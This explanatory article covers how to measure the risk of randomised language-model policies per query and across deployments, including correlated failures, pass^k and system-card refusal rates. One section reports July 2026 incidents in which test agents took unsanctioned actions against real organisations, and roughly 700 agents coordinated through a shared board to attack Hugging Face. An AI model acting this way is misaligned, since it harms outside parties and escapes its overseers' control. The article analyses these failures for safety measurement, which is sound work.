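# Judging the risk of randomised AI policies: single queries or whole deployments

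## What does it mean to judge a randomised policy by the query or by the deployment?

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an output or action, given its input and history. A randomised (or stochastic) policy assigns probabilities to several outputs and draws one, so the same input can get a good answer on one occasion and a bad one on the next. Chatbots and AI agents that run on large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time, normally follow randomised policies. Developers test them for safety before release, often by giving the model a set of prompts and counting the harmful answers, which gives a rate per prompt. The model then receives far more prompts from the public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare hundreds to thousands of test queries with billions a day in use. Whether a rate for single answers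 is a fair guide to the risk of all those queries together depends first on where the randomness comes from.

### How a language model produces a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. The scores and resulting probabilities are 2.5 and 63.7% for looking up the order, 1.35 and 20.2% for escalating the case, 1.0 and 14.2% for asking a clarifying question, and −1.0 and 1.9% for denying the request. Each action is assigned a slice of the interval from 0 to 1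 as wide as its probability. The decoder, the part of the program that picks the token, draws a random number from that interval and takes the action whose slice contains it. The agent therefore denies the request about one time in fifty, even though denial has by far the lowest score.

Temperature, written T, is the number each score is divided by before softmax. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones above. At T = 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% and the probability of denial falls to about 0.1%. At T = 2, they are 45.3% and 7.9%. Changing T doesn't change the model or its scores. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, and a decoder that always picks that token is called greedy.

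Operators can also cut off the tail of unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the toy agent at T = 1 would keep its three most likely actions and could never issue a denial.

A real answer runs to many tokens. After each draw, the decoder appends the new token to the text and the model computes fresh scores, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. For any fixed input, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. This distribution is too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn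 (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that, in practice, the way to learn about the distribution is to sample from it.

### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding returns a single answer from this set, in principle the same one each time. A tester who runs the toy agent greedily sees it look up the order in every trial and records no denials. Her result would be the same whether the agent was later deployed at T = 0.5 or T = 2, because dividing all the scores by the same number does not change their ranking. The result is correct for a greedy agent but doesn't show how often a sampling agent goes wrong.

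The greedy answer is also not always the most likely one. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 60% of the time and with compliance 40% of the time, and that the refusals divide evenly among ten wordings while compliance has only one. The greedy answer is then a refusal with a probability of 6%, while the compliant answer has a probability of 40%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the same point about memorised text, where sampling can produce passages that a greedy test misses even though they are more probable than the greedy one.

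All this matters because, according to the same work, people rarely use greedy decoding in practice. It is common in safety testing, however, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls a single answer at temperature zero "the de facto standard in many safety evaluations". Scholten and colleagues examined models after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove particular knowledge. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but ordinary sampling recovered much of it.

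Testers can no longer choose the temperature for some newer commercial models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default setting of temperature, top-k or top-p, and adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that the outputs of hosted models vary at temperature zero. When a test takes one answer per prompt from such models, each answer is a single random draw, and repeating the test may well give a different score.

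### Queries, runs and deployments

A query is one input that calls for one output. For a chatbot it is usually a user's message; for an agent it is a single decision point, such as when the support agent must look up, escalate, ask or deny. A run (also called a trajectory or episode) is one connected sequence of decisions, such as everything the agent does on one refund dispute. Queries within a run are not separate trials, because each output can affect later inputs. In the loop Hydari and Iqbal describe, the program reads the model's output as an action, the outside world returns an observation, and that observation becomes part of the next input. If the agent happens to escalate instead of looking up the order, every later query in the run changes. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) accordingly defines a policy as a possibly random choice of action given the history, and takes the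 distribution over whole runs as the thing to evaluate.

A deployment is all the queries or runs that a system handles over a stated period or volume of use. The period or volume must be stated because a deployment-level figure is meaningless without the number of queries it covers.

Per-query risk, written p, is the probability that one sampled output to a given query is harmful. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk. It depends on the query and the decoding settings as well as the model. In the toy case, if denial is the harmful action, changing only the temperature makes p about 0.1%, 1.9% or 7.9%.

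The value of p also depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, a wider one adds any failure to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. Each definition gives its own p, and so its own forecast of incidents. The paper's rates are also averages over 90 prompts. Most published figures for p are averages of this kind, so they describe a typical query in some collection, and the rate for an individual query can differ greatly from that average.

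### From one query to n

Deployment-level risk is any measure that someone takes on the distribution of harm over the whole deployment. The two simplest measures need only p and the number of queries, n, provided that every query has the same p and that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one query makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. (Failures in real systems often share a cause, which upsets the second calculation below.)

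The expected count is the average number of harmful outputs. Score each query 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each then contributes p on average, and n of them contribute

np.

*Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses exactly this product, query volume times estimated failure probability, to turn test results into expected incidents.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output. It is easiest to reach from the other side. A single query passes without harm with probability 1 − p. Independence allows multiplication, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one fails is

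1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Where the queries differ in risk, Jones and colleagues multiply together each query's own chance of passing and subtract the product from one.

The two figures are close when np is small, differing by at most (np)²/2. At np = 0.01 the aggregate risk is 0.995% against 1%, and at np = 0.1 it is 9.5% against 10%. The approximation fails as np approaches 1, and above 1 the product cannot be a probability. For small p, a better approximation of the aggregate risk at any volume is 1 − e^(−np), because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). The figures differ because the expected count includes every failure in a deployment, while aggregate risk is the probability of at least one.

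If each query has a one-in-a-million risk of failure and a deployment handles a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure, is 63%. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The average is one because the deployments with two or more failures offset those with none. If a million queries is a day's traffic, the operator should expect about 365 failures a year and about 134 days without any.

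Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but conflate the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. They write that such a model would on average produce at least one harmful output each day, and support this with the line 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the per-query risk. The average is right, but the left-hand side is the probability of at least one harmful output in a day, which is about 0.63. A reader who took the line literally would think a daily failure certain, though the paper's method for estimating per-query risk does not depend on the footnote.

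The table below gives the aggregate risk for three levels of p, with the expected count in brackets.

| Per-query risk | 1,000 queries | 1 million queries | 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% (1) | ≈100% (1,000) | ≈100% (1 million) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% (0.01) | 99.995% (10) | ≈100% (10,000) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% (0.0001) | 9.5% (0.1) | ≈100% (100) |

At a billion queries, aggregate risk no longer distinguishes the three systems. All are practically certain to fail at least once, but one fails about a hundred times and another about a million times, so a comparison at that scale has to use the expected number of failures. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, aggregate risk is more useful than the expected number, because what matters is whether the harm happens at all. To hold aggregate risk to 1% over a billion queries, an operator would need a per-query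 risk, p, of about one in 100 billion.

We can also read the left-hand column as a safety test. A developer who samples a thousand answers from a system that fails once in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, yet the same system is all but certain to fail within its first million queries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk. That is slightly too strong if it refers to the average result of many small tests, because for a fixed p the expected share of failures in a random sample equals p. But most small tests of a rare failure turn up no failures, and a few give a rate that is far too high, so a developer who runs only one will usually underestimate the risk.

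### Two different disputes

People who object to per-query figures may be making either of two complaints, and evidence relevant to one may be useless for judging the other.

Under the assumptions above, p and n fix both measures, so the per-query figure predicts what happens over a deployment. The complaint that it does not is a factual one, about whether those assumptions hold and whether anyone has measured p properly. Jones and colleagues argue that standard evaluations can miss failures simply because they use far fewer queries than a deployment does, even when both sets of queries come from the same source. Better measurement could in principle settle disagreements of this sort.

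The other complaint is evaluative and concerns the level at which a limit on risk should apply. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that the proper unit of analysis is the whole "deployment policy", the arrangement of models, retrieval, checks and human reviewers that handles requests. Yet their hard limit on critical failures is a maximum probability per request. Duffey places the limits on runs. The probability that a run breaks a constraint must stay below one threshold, and the average loss among the worst runs must stay below another. He calls any evaluation that does not simulate the distribution of outcomes "incomplete by definition". This follows from his definition of alignment as a property of that distribution, but somebody who thinks each decision should meet its own standard has no reason to accept that definition.

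With n fixed, either kind of limit converts into the other, because a cap of ε on each query allows up to nε expected failures. When traffic grows, the two limits allow different numbers of expected failures. Under a cap of one in a million per query, a service that expands from a million queries a day to a billion can go from one expected failure a day to a thousand without breaking its limit. Under a cap of one expected failure a day, the same service would have to reduce its per-query risk to one in a billion. Two people could agree on p, n and every number in the table and still disagree about which limit the service should follow.

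## What does the per-query figure leave out?

Sometimes it leaves out nothing that matters. Suppose a support agent wrongly refuses one refund in a thousand, each wrong refusal costs the company £20 to put right, and 10,000 customers ask for refunds in a month. The company should expect to pay 10,000 × 0.001 × £20, or £200 a month. This holds even if the wrong refusals tend to come all at once, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the parts depend on one another. For queries with risks p₁ to pₙ, the expected count is always

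p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

which is the average per-query risk times the volume. If some failures cost more than others, the company can multiply each risk by the average cost of a failure on that query before adding.

If harms add up and only the expected total matters, multiplying the average per-query risk by volume gives that total exactly. The average has to cover the queries that the deployment receives, in the right proportions. The failures need not be independent, although they must be for the aggregate risk formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to hold.

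### One draw or ten thousand

With p still 0.001 and n still 10,000, most deployments will have around 10 failures if the system makes a fresh random draw for each query. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically falls from its average, is 3.2. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%.

Now suppose the operator randomises only once, at launch, by picking one of a thousand configurations at random. One of them fails on every query and the other 999 never fail. For anyone who doesn't know which one was picked, each query still has a 0.001 risk of failure, and the expected number of failures is still 10. But the deployment has a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of 10,000.

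In an intermediate case, an agent might handle the 10,000 queries in 100 runs of 100, with one draw per run. This could happen if an early misreading of the instructions spoils everything the agent does afterwards. The chance of any failure is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and each failed run produces 100 failures. The per-query risk and expected number of failures don't change.

If a thousand operators each launch such a system, they should expect 10,000 failures in total under any of these arrangements. With fresh draws, nearly every operator has about ten failures, whereas with one draw per launch, on average one operator has 10,000 failures and the others have none. A regulator who cares only about the national total could treat the arrangements as equivalent, but the operators and their customers probably would not.

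Whether a test can tell them apart depends on how the tester collects the answers. If she queries the configuration about to go into service, a single answer is enough. If she launches the system afresh for every query, she will correctly measure a risk of about 0.1% but cannot know that the failures would all occur together. To find that out, she would have to send several queries to each launch and compare the launches.

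### Bounds that hold under any dependence

The individual risks pᵢ put limits on the aggregate risk even when we don't know how the failures are correlated. The aggregate risk is at least as large as the largest pᵢ, because a deployment has a failure whenever its riskiest query fails. It is no larger than the sum of the pᵢ, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This upper limit is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. The sum can overstate the chance of at least one failure because it counts a deployment with three failures three times.

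Neither limit can be tightened without more information. Aggregate risk equals the lower limit when the riskiest query fails whenever any other does. It equals the upper limit when no two queries ever fail in the same deployment or, if the per-query risks sum to more than 1, when every deployment has at least one failure. In the main example the limits are 0.1% and 100%, a range too wide to be of much use.

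These bounds on aggregate risk are more useful when the expected count is small. With 10,000 queries at one in a million each, aggregate risk lies between 0.0001% and 1%, and is 0.995% if failures are independent. An operator who keeps the sum of the risks below 1% therefore keeps aggregate risk below 1%, whatever the dependence between failures. This means a risk budget, a total allowance shared among individual decisions, can be based on Boole's inequality alone. Aggregate risk can still be higher than it would be under independence. In the earlier example of a million queries at one in a million, it was 63% assuming independence, but a system that failed exactly once in every deployment would have the same expected count and an aggregate risk of 100%.

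The same limits apply to systems built from several agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives them for the probability that every component succeeds. If four components each succeed 75% of the time, the chance of at least one failure could be anything from 25% to 100%. If the failures were independent, it would be 68%.

If two components tend to fail on the same occasions, the independence formula overstates the chance that at least one fails and understates the chance that both do. It therefore overstates the risk for a chain in which every step must work. But if one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, the formula understates the risk, because harm gets through when both fail.

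### Unequal queries and uncertain rates

Two kinds of variation in p have opposite effects on aggregate risk, and an average hides both.

If the risks differ from query to query but the failures are independent, the aggregate risk is higher than the figure computed from the mean, because for a fixed total risk the chance of no failures is greatest when all the risks are equal. For 1,000 queries with a mean risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is 63% if every query has that risk. It rises to 75% if two queries have a risk of 50% and the rest have none, and to 100% if one query is certain to fail and the rest have no risk.

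Milder differences in risk between queries barely change the aggregate risk. With half the queries at 0.01% and half at 0.19%, it is 63.25% instead of 63.23%. The larger gap comes from the few queries that are very likely to fail, which is one reason to look separately at worst-query risk, the largest per-query risk in a deployment.

The effect reverses when all queries in a deployment share one unknown failure rate. Suppose the rate has a 90% chance of being 0.01% and a 10% chance of being 0.91%, depending perhaps on whether an update went wrong. The mean rate is again 0.001, so the expected number of failures in 1,000 queries is still 1. The chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to 19%, since most deployments now have the low rate, but the chance of five or more rises from 0.4% to about 9.5%.

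We can't tell from a report that risk "varies around a mean of 0.1%" whether aggregate risk is higher or lower than the simple formula suggests. That depends on whether the risk varies between queries within a deployment or between the deployments that might have occurred.

### Common causes

A common cause is a shared defect or condition that makes many failures occur together. Let g be the probability that such a cause is present and guarantees at least one failure, and let R be the aggregate risk when it is absent. Then the aggregate risk is

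g + (1 − g)R.

Aggregate risk can't fall below g, however safe the individual queries become. Suppose each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10-million risk of failing by itself, so that R is 0.1%, and suppose g is 1%. Aggregate risk is then 1.10%. If the developer reduces the separate risks tenfold, aggregate risk falls only to 1.01%.

In the main example, tying the failures together lowered aggregate risk while per-query risk stayed at 0.001. The common cause here raises aggregate risk because it adds failures that the one-in-10-million figure didn't include. If the cause makes every query fail, the true per-query risk is slightly above 1%, but a tester who works only while the cause is absent will measure one in 10 million. Sending a million test queries to one version of the system on one afternoon gives only one observation of g, even though it gives a million observations of the separate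 failures.

The formula also describes layers of checking, if R is the chance that independent checks all miss a harmful output. Three checks that each miss 10% of harmful outputs have an R of 0.1%. If they also share a blind spot that covers 1% of harmful outputs, 1.1% get through, and adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 1%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a related model, in which a group of agents behave identically with probability ρ and independently otherwise. If each agent fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is at least ρq.

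*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the randomness of sampling from errors specific to each question, using questions that call for rough numerical estimates. For a given question, the errors in repeated draws from one model were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and +0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average errors of different models on the same questions correlated at 0.827, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme answers. Sampling does seem to supply a fresh draw each time, but the draws surround an answer that is wrong in much the same direction for everyone. These are estimation errors, not safety failures. If harmful answers follow the same pattern, the risk will vary by question, and a thousand users who ask the same badly handled question will all face a high risk.

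*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. The models that seem best suited to checking a good model's work are therefore often the ones most likely to repeat its mistakes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two agents over 18,000 tasks, with the first passing its work to the second. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. The handoff may explain some of this overlap, since the second agent has to work with whatever it receives. But replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the association, so the shared model seems to account for part of it. Whether the different model came from the same company or another made no significant difference.

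It is tempting to summarise dependence with a single correlation between pairs of failures. This can mislead because a tiny correlation matters a great deal at volume. If every pair of queries has correlation ρ, the variance of the count (the square of the standard deviation) is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When the policy makes one draw per run of 100 queries, queries in the same run fail together and queries in different runs are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.0099, which few tests would detect, but the standard deviation of the number of failures is 32, compared with 3.2 if all queries were independent.

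Pairwise figures also don't determine the probability that three or more events occur together. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two cases that no amount of data on pairs could distinguish. In both, each of three components succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure is 60.8% in one case and 67.0% in the other.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real results. There were 17 mathematics problems out of 330 (5.2%) that all 67 models he tested got wrong, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. He attributes the excess to a common cause that pairwise statistics miss. Seventeen is a small count, and his 95% interval for the rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail at once, though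 for someone relying on the test this would be a common cause too.

### Which measure suits which harm

The table sets the three arrangements from the main example side by side, with 10,000 queries in each.

| Measure | Fresh draw per query | One draw per run of 100 | One draw per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the count | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
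| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures | ≈0% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Average failures in the worst 1% of deployments | 19 | 148 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures beyond the first 50 | ≈0 | 5.2 | 9.95 |

Aggregate risk and the measures of bad outcomes rank the arrangements in opposite orders. A single draw per deployment is about a thousand times safer than fresh draws if the first failure would be a catastrophe and later ones would add little. But it is the most dangerous of the three arrangements if a few failures are tolerable and many would be ruinous. Each ranking is correct under its own assumption about how harm grows with the number of failures.

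The last row shows that this can matter even to someone who cares only about averages. Suppose the refund company's staff can find and reverse up to 50 wrong refusals a month at no real cost, and any customers beyond those 50 lose their money. With fresh draws, the staff can reverse every wrong refusal in practically every month, so the expected number of customers who lose money is close to zero. With one draw per deployment, it is almost ten. The expected number of wrong refusals is 10 in both cases, but it no longer measures the harm, because harm doesn't add up query by query when staff can reverse the first 50.

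The average over the worst 1% of deployments is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. An analyst ranks the possible deployments by total loss and averages the losses over a chosen share at the bad end. Duffey's limit on the average loss among the worst runs is of this type. CVaR reflects how bad the bad cases are, which aggregate risk does not, but it depends heavily on the share chosen. For the worst 10% of deployments, the figure is 100 failures both for one draw per run and for one draw per deployment, because all the failures fall within that 10% in each arrangement, and the two figures differ only when the share is smaller.

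The full distribution of the failure count contains everything in the table and is the safest thing to report where an operator can estimate it. It is also the hardest to estimate, because its far end depends on rare shared causes of failure that may never appear in testing. Even a complete distribution counts all failures equally. An analyst can correct this by using a severity-weighted loss and taking its average, its CVaR or its whole distribution.

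### Severity and consistency in agent tests

A prominent attempt to measure more than average success comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions, put them in a similar order and consume similar resources.
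- Robustness covers how far success falls when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Their safety score is a severity-weighted average:

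1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The researchers keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average because they regard violations as "a tail phenomenon", and averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. This is a good argument, but it also counts against the safety score. That agent would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that committed a low-level violation on 4% of tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). Only the separate figures for frequency and severity, which the researchers do report, distinguish the two agents, and even the severity scale treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a low-level violation.

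The metric for consistent outcomes helps distinguish unequal queries from random ones. For each task, it takes the share of runs that succeed, doubles it, subtracts 1 and squares the result, and then averages over tasks. Of two agents with 50% accuracy, one that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. (With only five runs per task, as in this study, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score about 0.2 on average, because the share of successes in five runs is never exactly half and is often well away from it.) A high score doesn't imply good behaviour, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

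Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly and outcome consistency remained low. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the variation did not come from deliberate sampling. Agents in ordinary use may vary more. None of the twelve metrics measures whether failures on different tasks tend to happen together. A company could use them to find the tasks an agent handles unreliably, but it would need other evidence to judge the chance of many failures at once.

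### pass@k and pass^k

Tests of AI agents commonly use two other measures of repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k is sᵏ. The relevant figure is pass@k for a programmer who can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but pass^k for a bank whose agent must get every transfer right. The bank's aggregate risk over k attempts is 1 − pass^k.

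Testers estimate both pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of trials. If c of n trials succeed, the usual estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials out of ten, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because with only two failures, every set of eight trials includes a success.

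Yet an agent with a success rate of 80% has a 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The figures differ because the estimator is designed to be right on average over many repetitions of the ten-trial test, not to give the best forecast after any one of them. It gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and 0% after seven or fewer. If the true success rate is 80%, these results occur with probabilities of 10.7%, 26.8%, 30.2% and 32.2%, so the estimates average exactly 0.8⁸, which makes the estimator unbiased. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power is biased and would give 28.7% on average, because lucky tests raise the result by more than unlucky ones lower it.

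Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, which is a natural mistake. After 8 successes in 10, a forecaster who initially treated every success rate as equally likely would put the chance at 17.0%. The unbiased estimator is sensible for averaging over many tasks, where the errors tend to cancel out, but it is very noisy for one task. The researchers ran a refund-eligibility task 16 times for each of several simulated customers, and their pass^8 figures range from 23% (14 successes) to 50% (15 successes). One more success more than doubled the score.

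The pass^k metric describes repeated attempts at the same task, but a deployment usually contains a mixture of tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an average pass^8 of 80%, since repeating a task changes nothing. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 16.8%. Yet if eight users arrive with tasks drawn independently at random, both agents have a 16.8% chance of satisfying all eight users.

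### Two incidents in July 2026

A cybersecurity exercise offers a rough check on whether failures occur independently in real agent systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, we would expect them to occur in about 18 runs.

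Part of the difference comes from pooling the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and had 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. But the actions are also clustered within Mythos 5's runs alone. Its 17 actions fell in 9 runs, when about 14 would be expected if the actions were independent, a difference of roughly four standard deviations.

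AISI says that the cases were not separate incidents and that most arose from one sustained line of activity. It also reports that faulty instructions in several runs led agents to believe they could not solve the task as intended, and that some agents used material an earlier agent had left in public. The 19 actions are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about how often such behaviour occurs. The counts don't give a rate for public use either, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled some safeguards.

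The other incident was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents found and used a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

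The share of agents that took part, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, would be badly wrong as an estimate of the per-agent risk, because the 1,200 had already found the board and so are not a fair sample of the agents launched. They also influenced one another, so a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which assumes they were independent, would be too small. If the full number launched was, say, 20,000, then 3.5% took part. If each agent independently had a 3.5% chance of joining, nearly every repetition of the evaluation would produce between about 650 and 750 attackers, with virtually no chance of none. But if agents join mainly because others have organised an attack, a repetition might well have no attackers, or thousands. METR had more than a thousand transcripts to study, but they amount to one observation for estimating how often a group of agents will organise in this way.

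## How do current safety tests report risk, and what do they miss?

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards include a "harmless response rate", the percentage of acceptable answers the model gave to a set of harmful requests. *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, with a margin of error of 0.29 percentage points. This combines 98.45% in the standard setting and 99.06% when the model reasons at length before answering. The rate is a share of outputs, so the average per-query risk on these requests was 1.24%.

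Anthropic calls these single-turn tests, "assessing a single response from the model to a user query". Each conversation ends after one answer, but the testers may have sent each request several times. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, they are about the size we would expect from 2,800 independent answers in each setting. If they are standard errors, the figure is about 720. Either way, they show only the uncertainty in the average, not how much the risk varied between requests.

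The 2026 cards keep the same basic form. Anthropic reports high harmless response rates on single-turn requests for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. It reports results for multi-turn conversations separately. Another of its 2026 cards also has separate sections on the malicious use of agents and on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The natural unit for these tests is a whole conversation or run, so their percentages can't simply be averaged with the single-turn rate.

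Scores near 100% can hide large differences in failure rates. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the harmful-request test "saturated" because that model had reached 99.78%. He is probably right if the question is whether the model usually refuses. But a model that failed a tenth as often would score 99.98%, and over a million such requests the two would produce 2,200 and 220 failures. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model scored 97.84%, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was nearly three times as high, at about 2.2% against 0.8%. The summary also lists changes to the test since earlier cards, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances, so rates from different cards are not strictly comparable.

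Each of these headline figures is an average over a test set of harmful requests. To calculate the expected number of harmful responses over a whole deployment, we would need to know how many such requests the model receives in use.

Public benchmarks are similar. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, by Keita Broadwater, describes the usual practice as taking one to three outputs per prompt, often at temperature zero, and averaging the results over a wide range of prompts. Angell and colleagues also find that many evaluations take a single output, especially when testing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some studies of misaligned behaviour, however, take hundreds of outputs.

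When a tester takes more than one output per prompt, the share of outputs that are harmful can differ widely from the share of prompts that produce a harmful output. Suppose she takes ten answers to each of 100 prompts and finds 20 harmful ones, which is 2% of the outputs. If all 20 came from two prompts, 2% of prompts produced a harmful answer, but if each came from a different prompt, 20% did. With one answer per prompt the two shares are the same, and readers can easily forget which one a paper is using when the number of samples goes up.

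### What one answer per prompt can measure

Testers can estimate average risk well from one answer to each of many prompts, even though one answer reveals very little about the risk of its own prompt. Suppose a tester can collect 9,000 outputs from a model that always fails on 5% of possible prompts and never on the rest. If she samples 90 prompts 100 times each, her estimate of the average has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, because she has observed only 90 prompts. If she sends 9,000 different prompts once each, the standard error is 0.23 points. If every prompt had the same 5% risk, the two designs would be equally accurate. New prompts are therefore generally better than repeats for estimating the expected number of failures, provided that the answers use the same decoding settings as the deployment.

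However, a developer cannot distinguish the two cases from the 9,000 single answers. Nor can the developer use them to estimate worst-query risk or to learn what happens when someone asks again after a refusal. Repeated sampling is the obvious way to find out.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks. For each model, they collected one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, or about 3.1 million in total. A smaller language model, trained for the task, judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

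| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 313 requests, 1.6% is five requests and 0.3% is one, so the greedy test barely separates the last four models. After 10,000 samples, their results differ widely. This is good evidence that a model that refuses a request in a one-answer test won't necessarily always refuse it.

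The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer can only go up with more samples. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones, every possible harmful answer has a nonzero probability. With enough samples, all five models would approach 100%. The right-hand column measures roughly the share of requests whose per-query risk is above one in 10,000.

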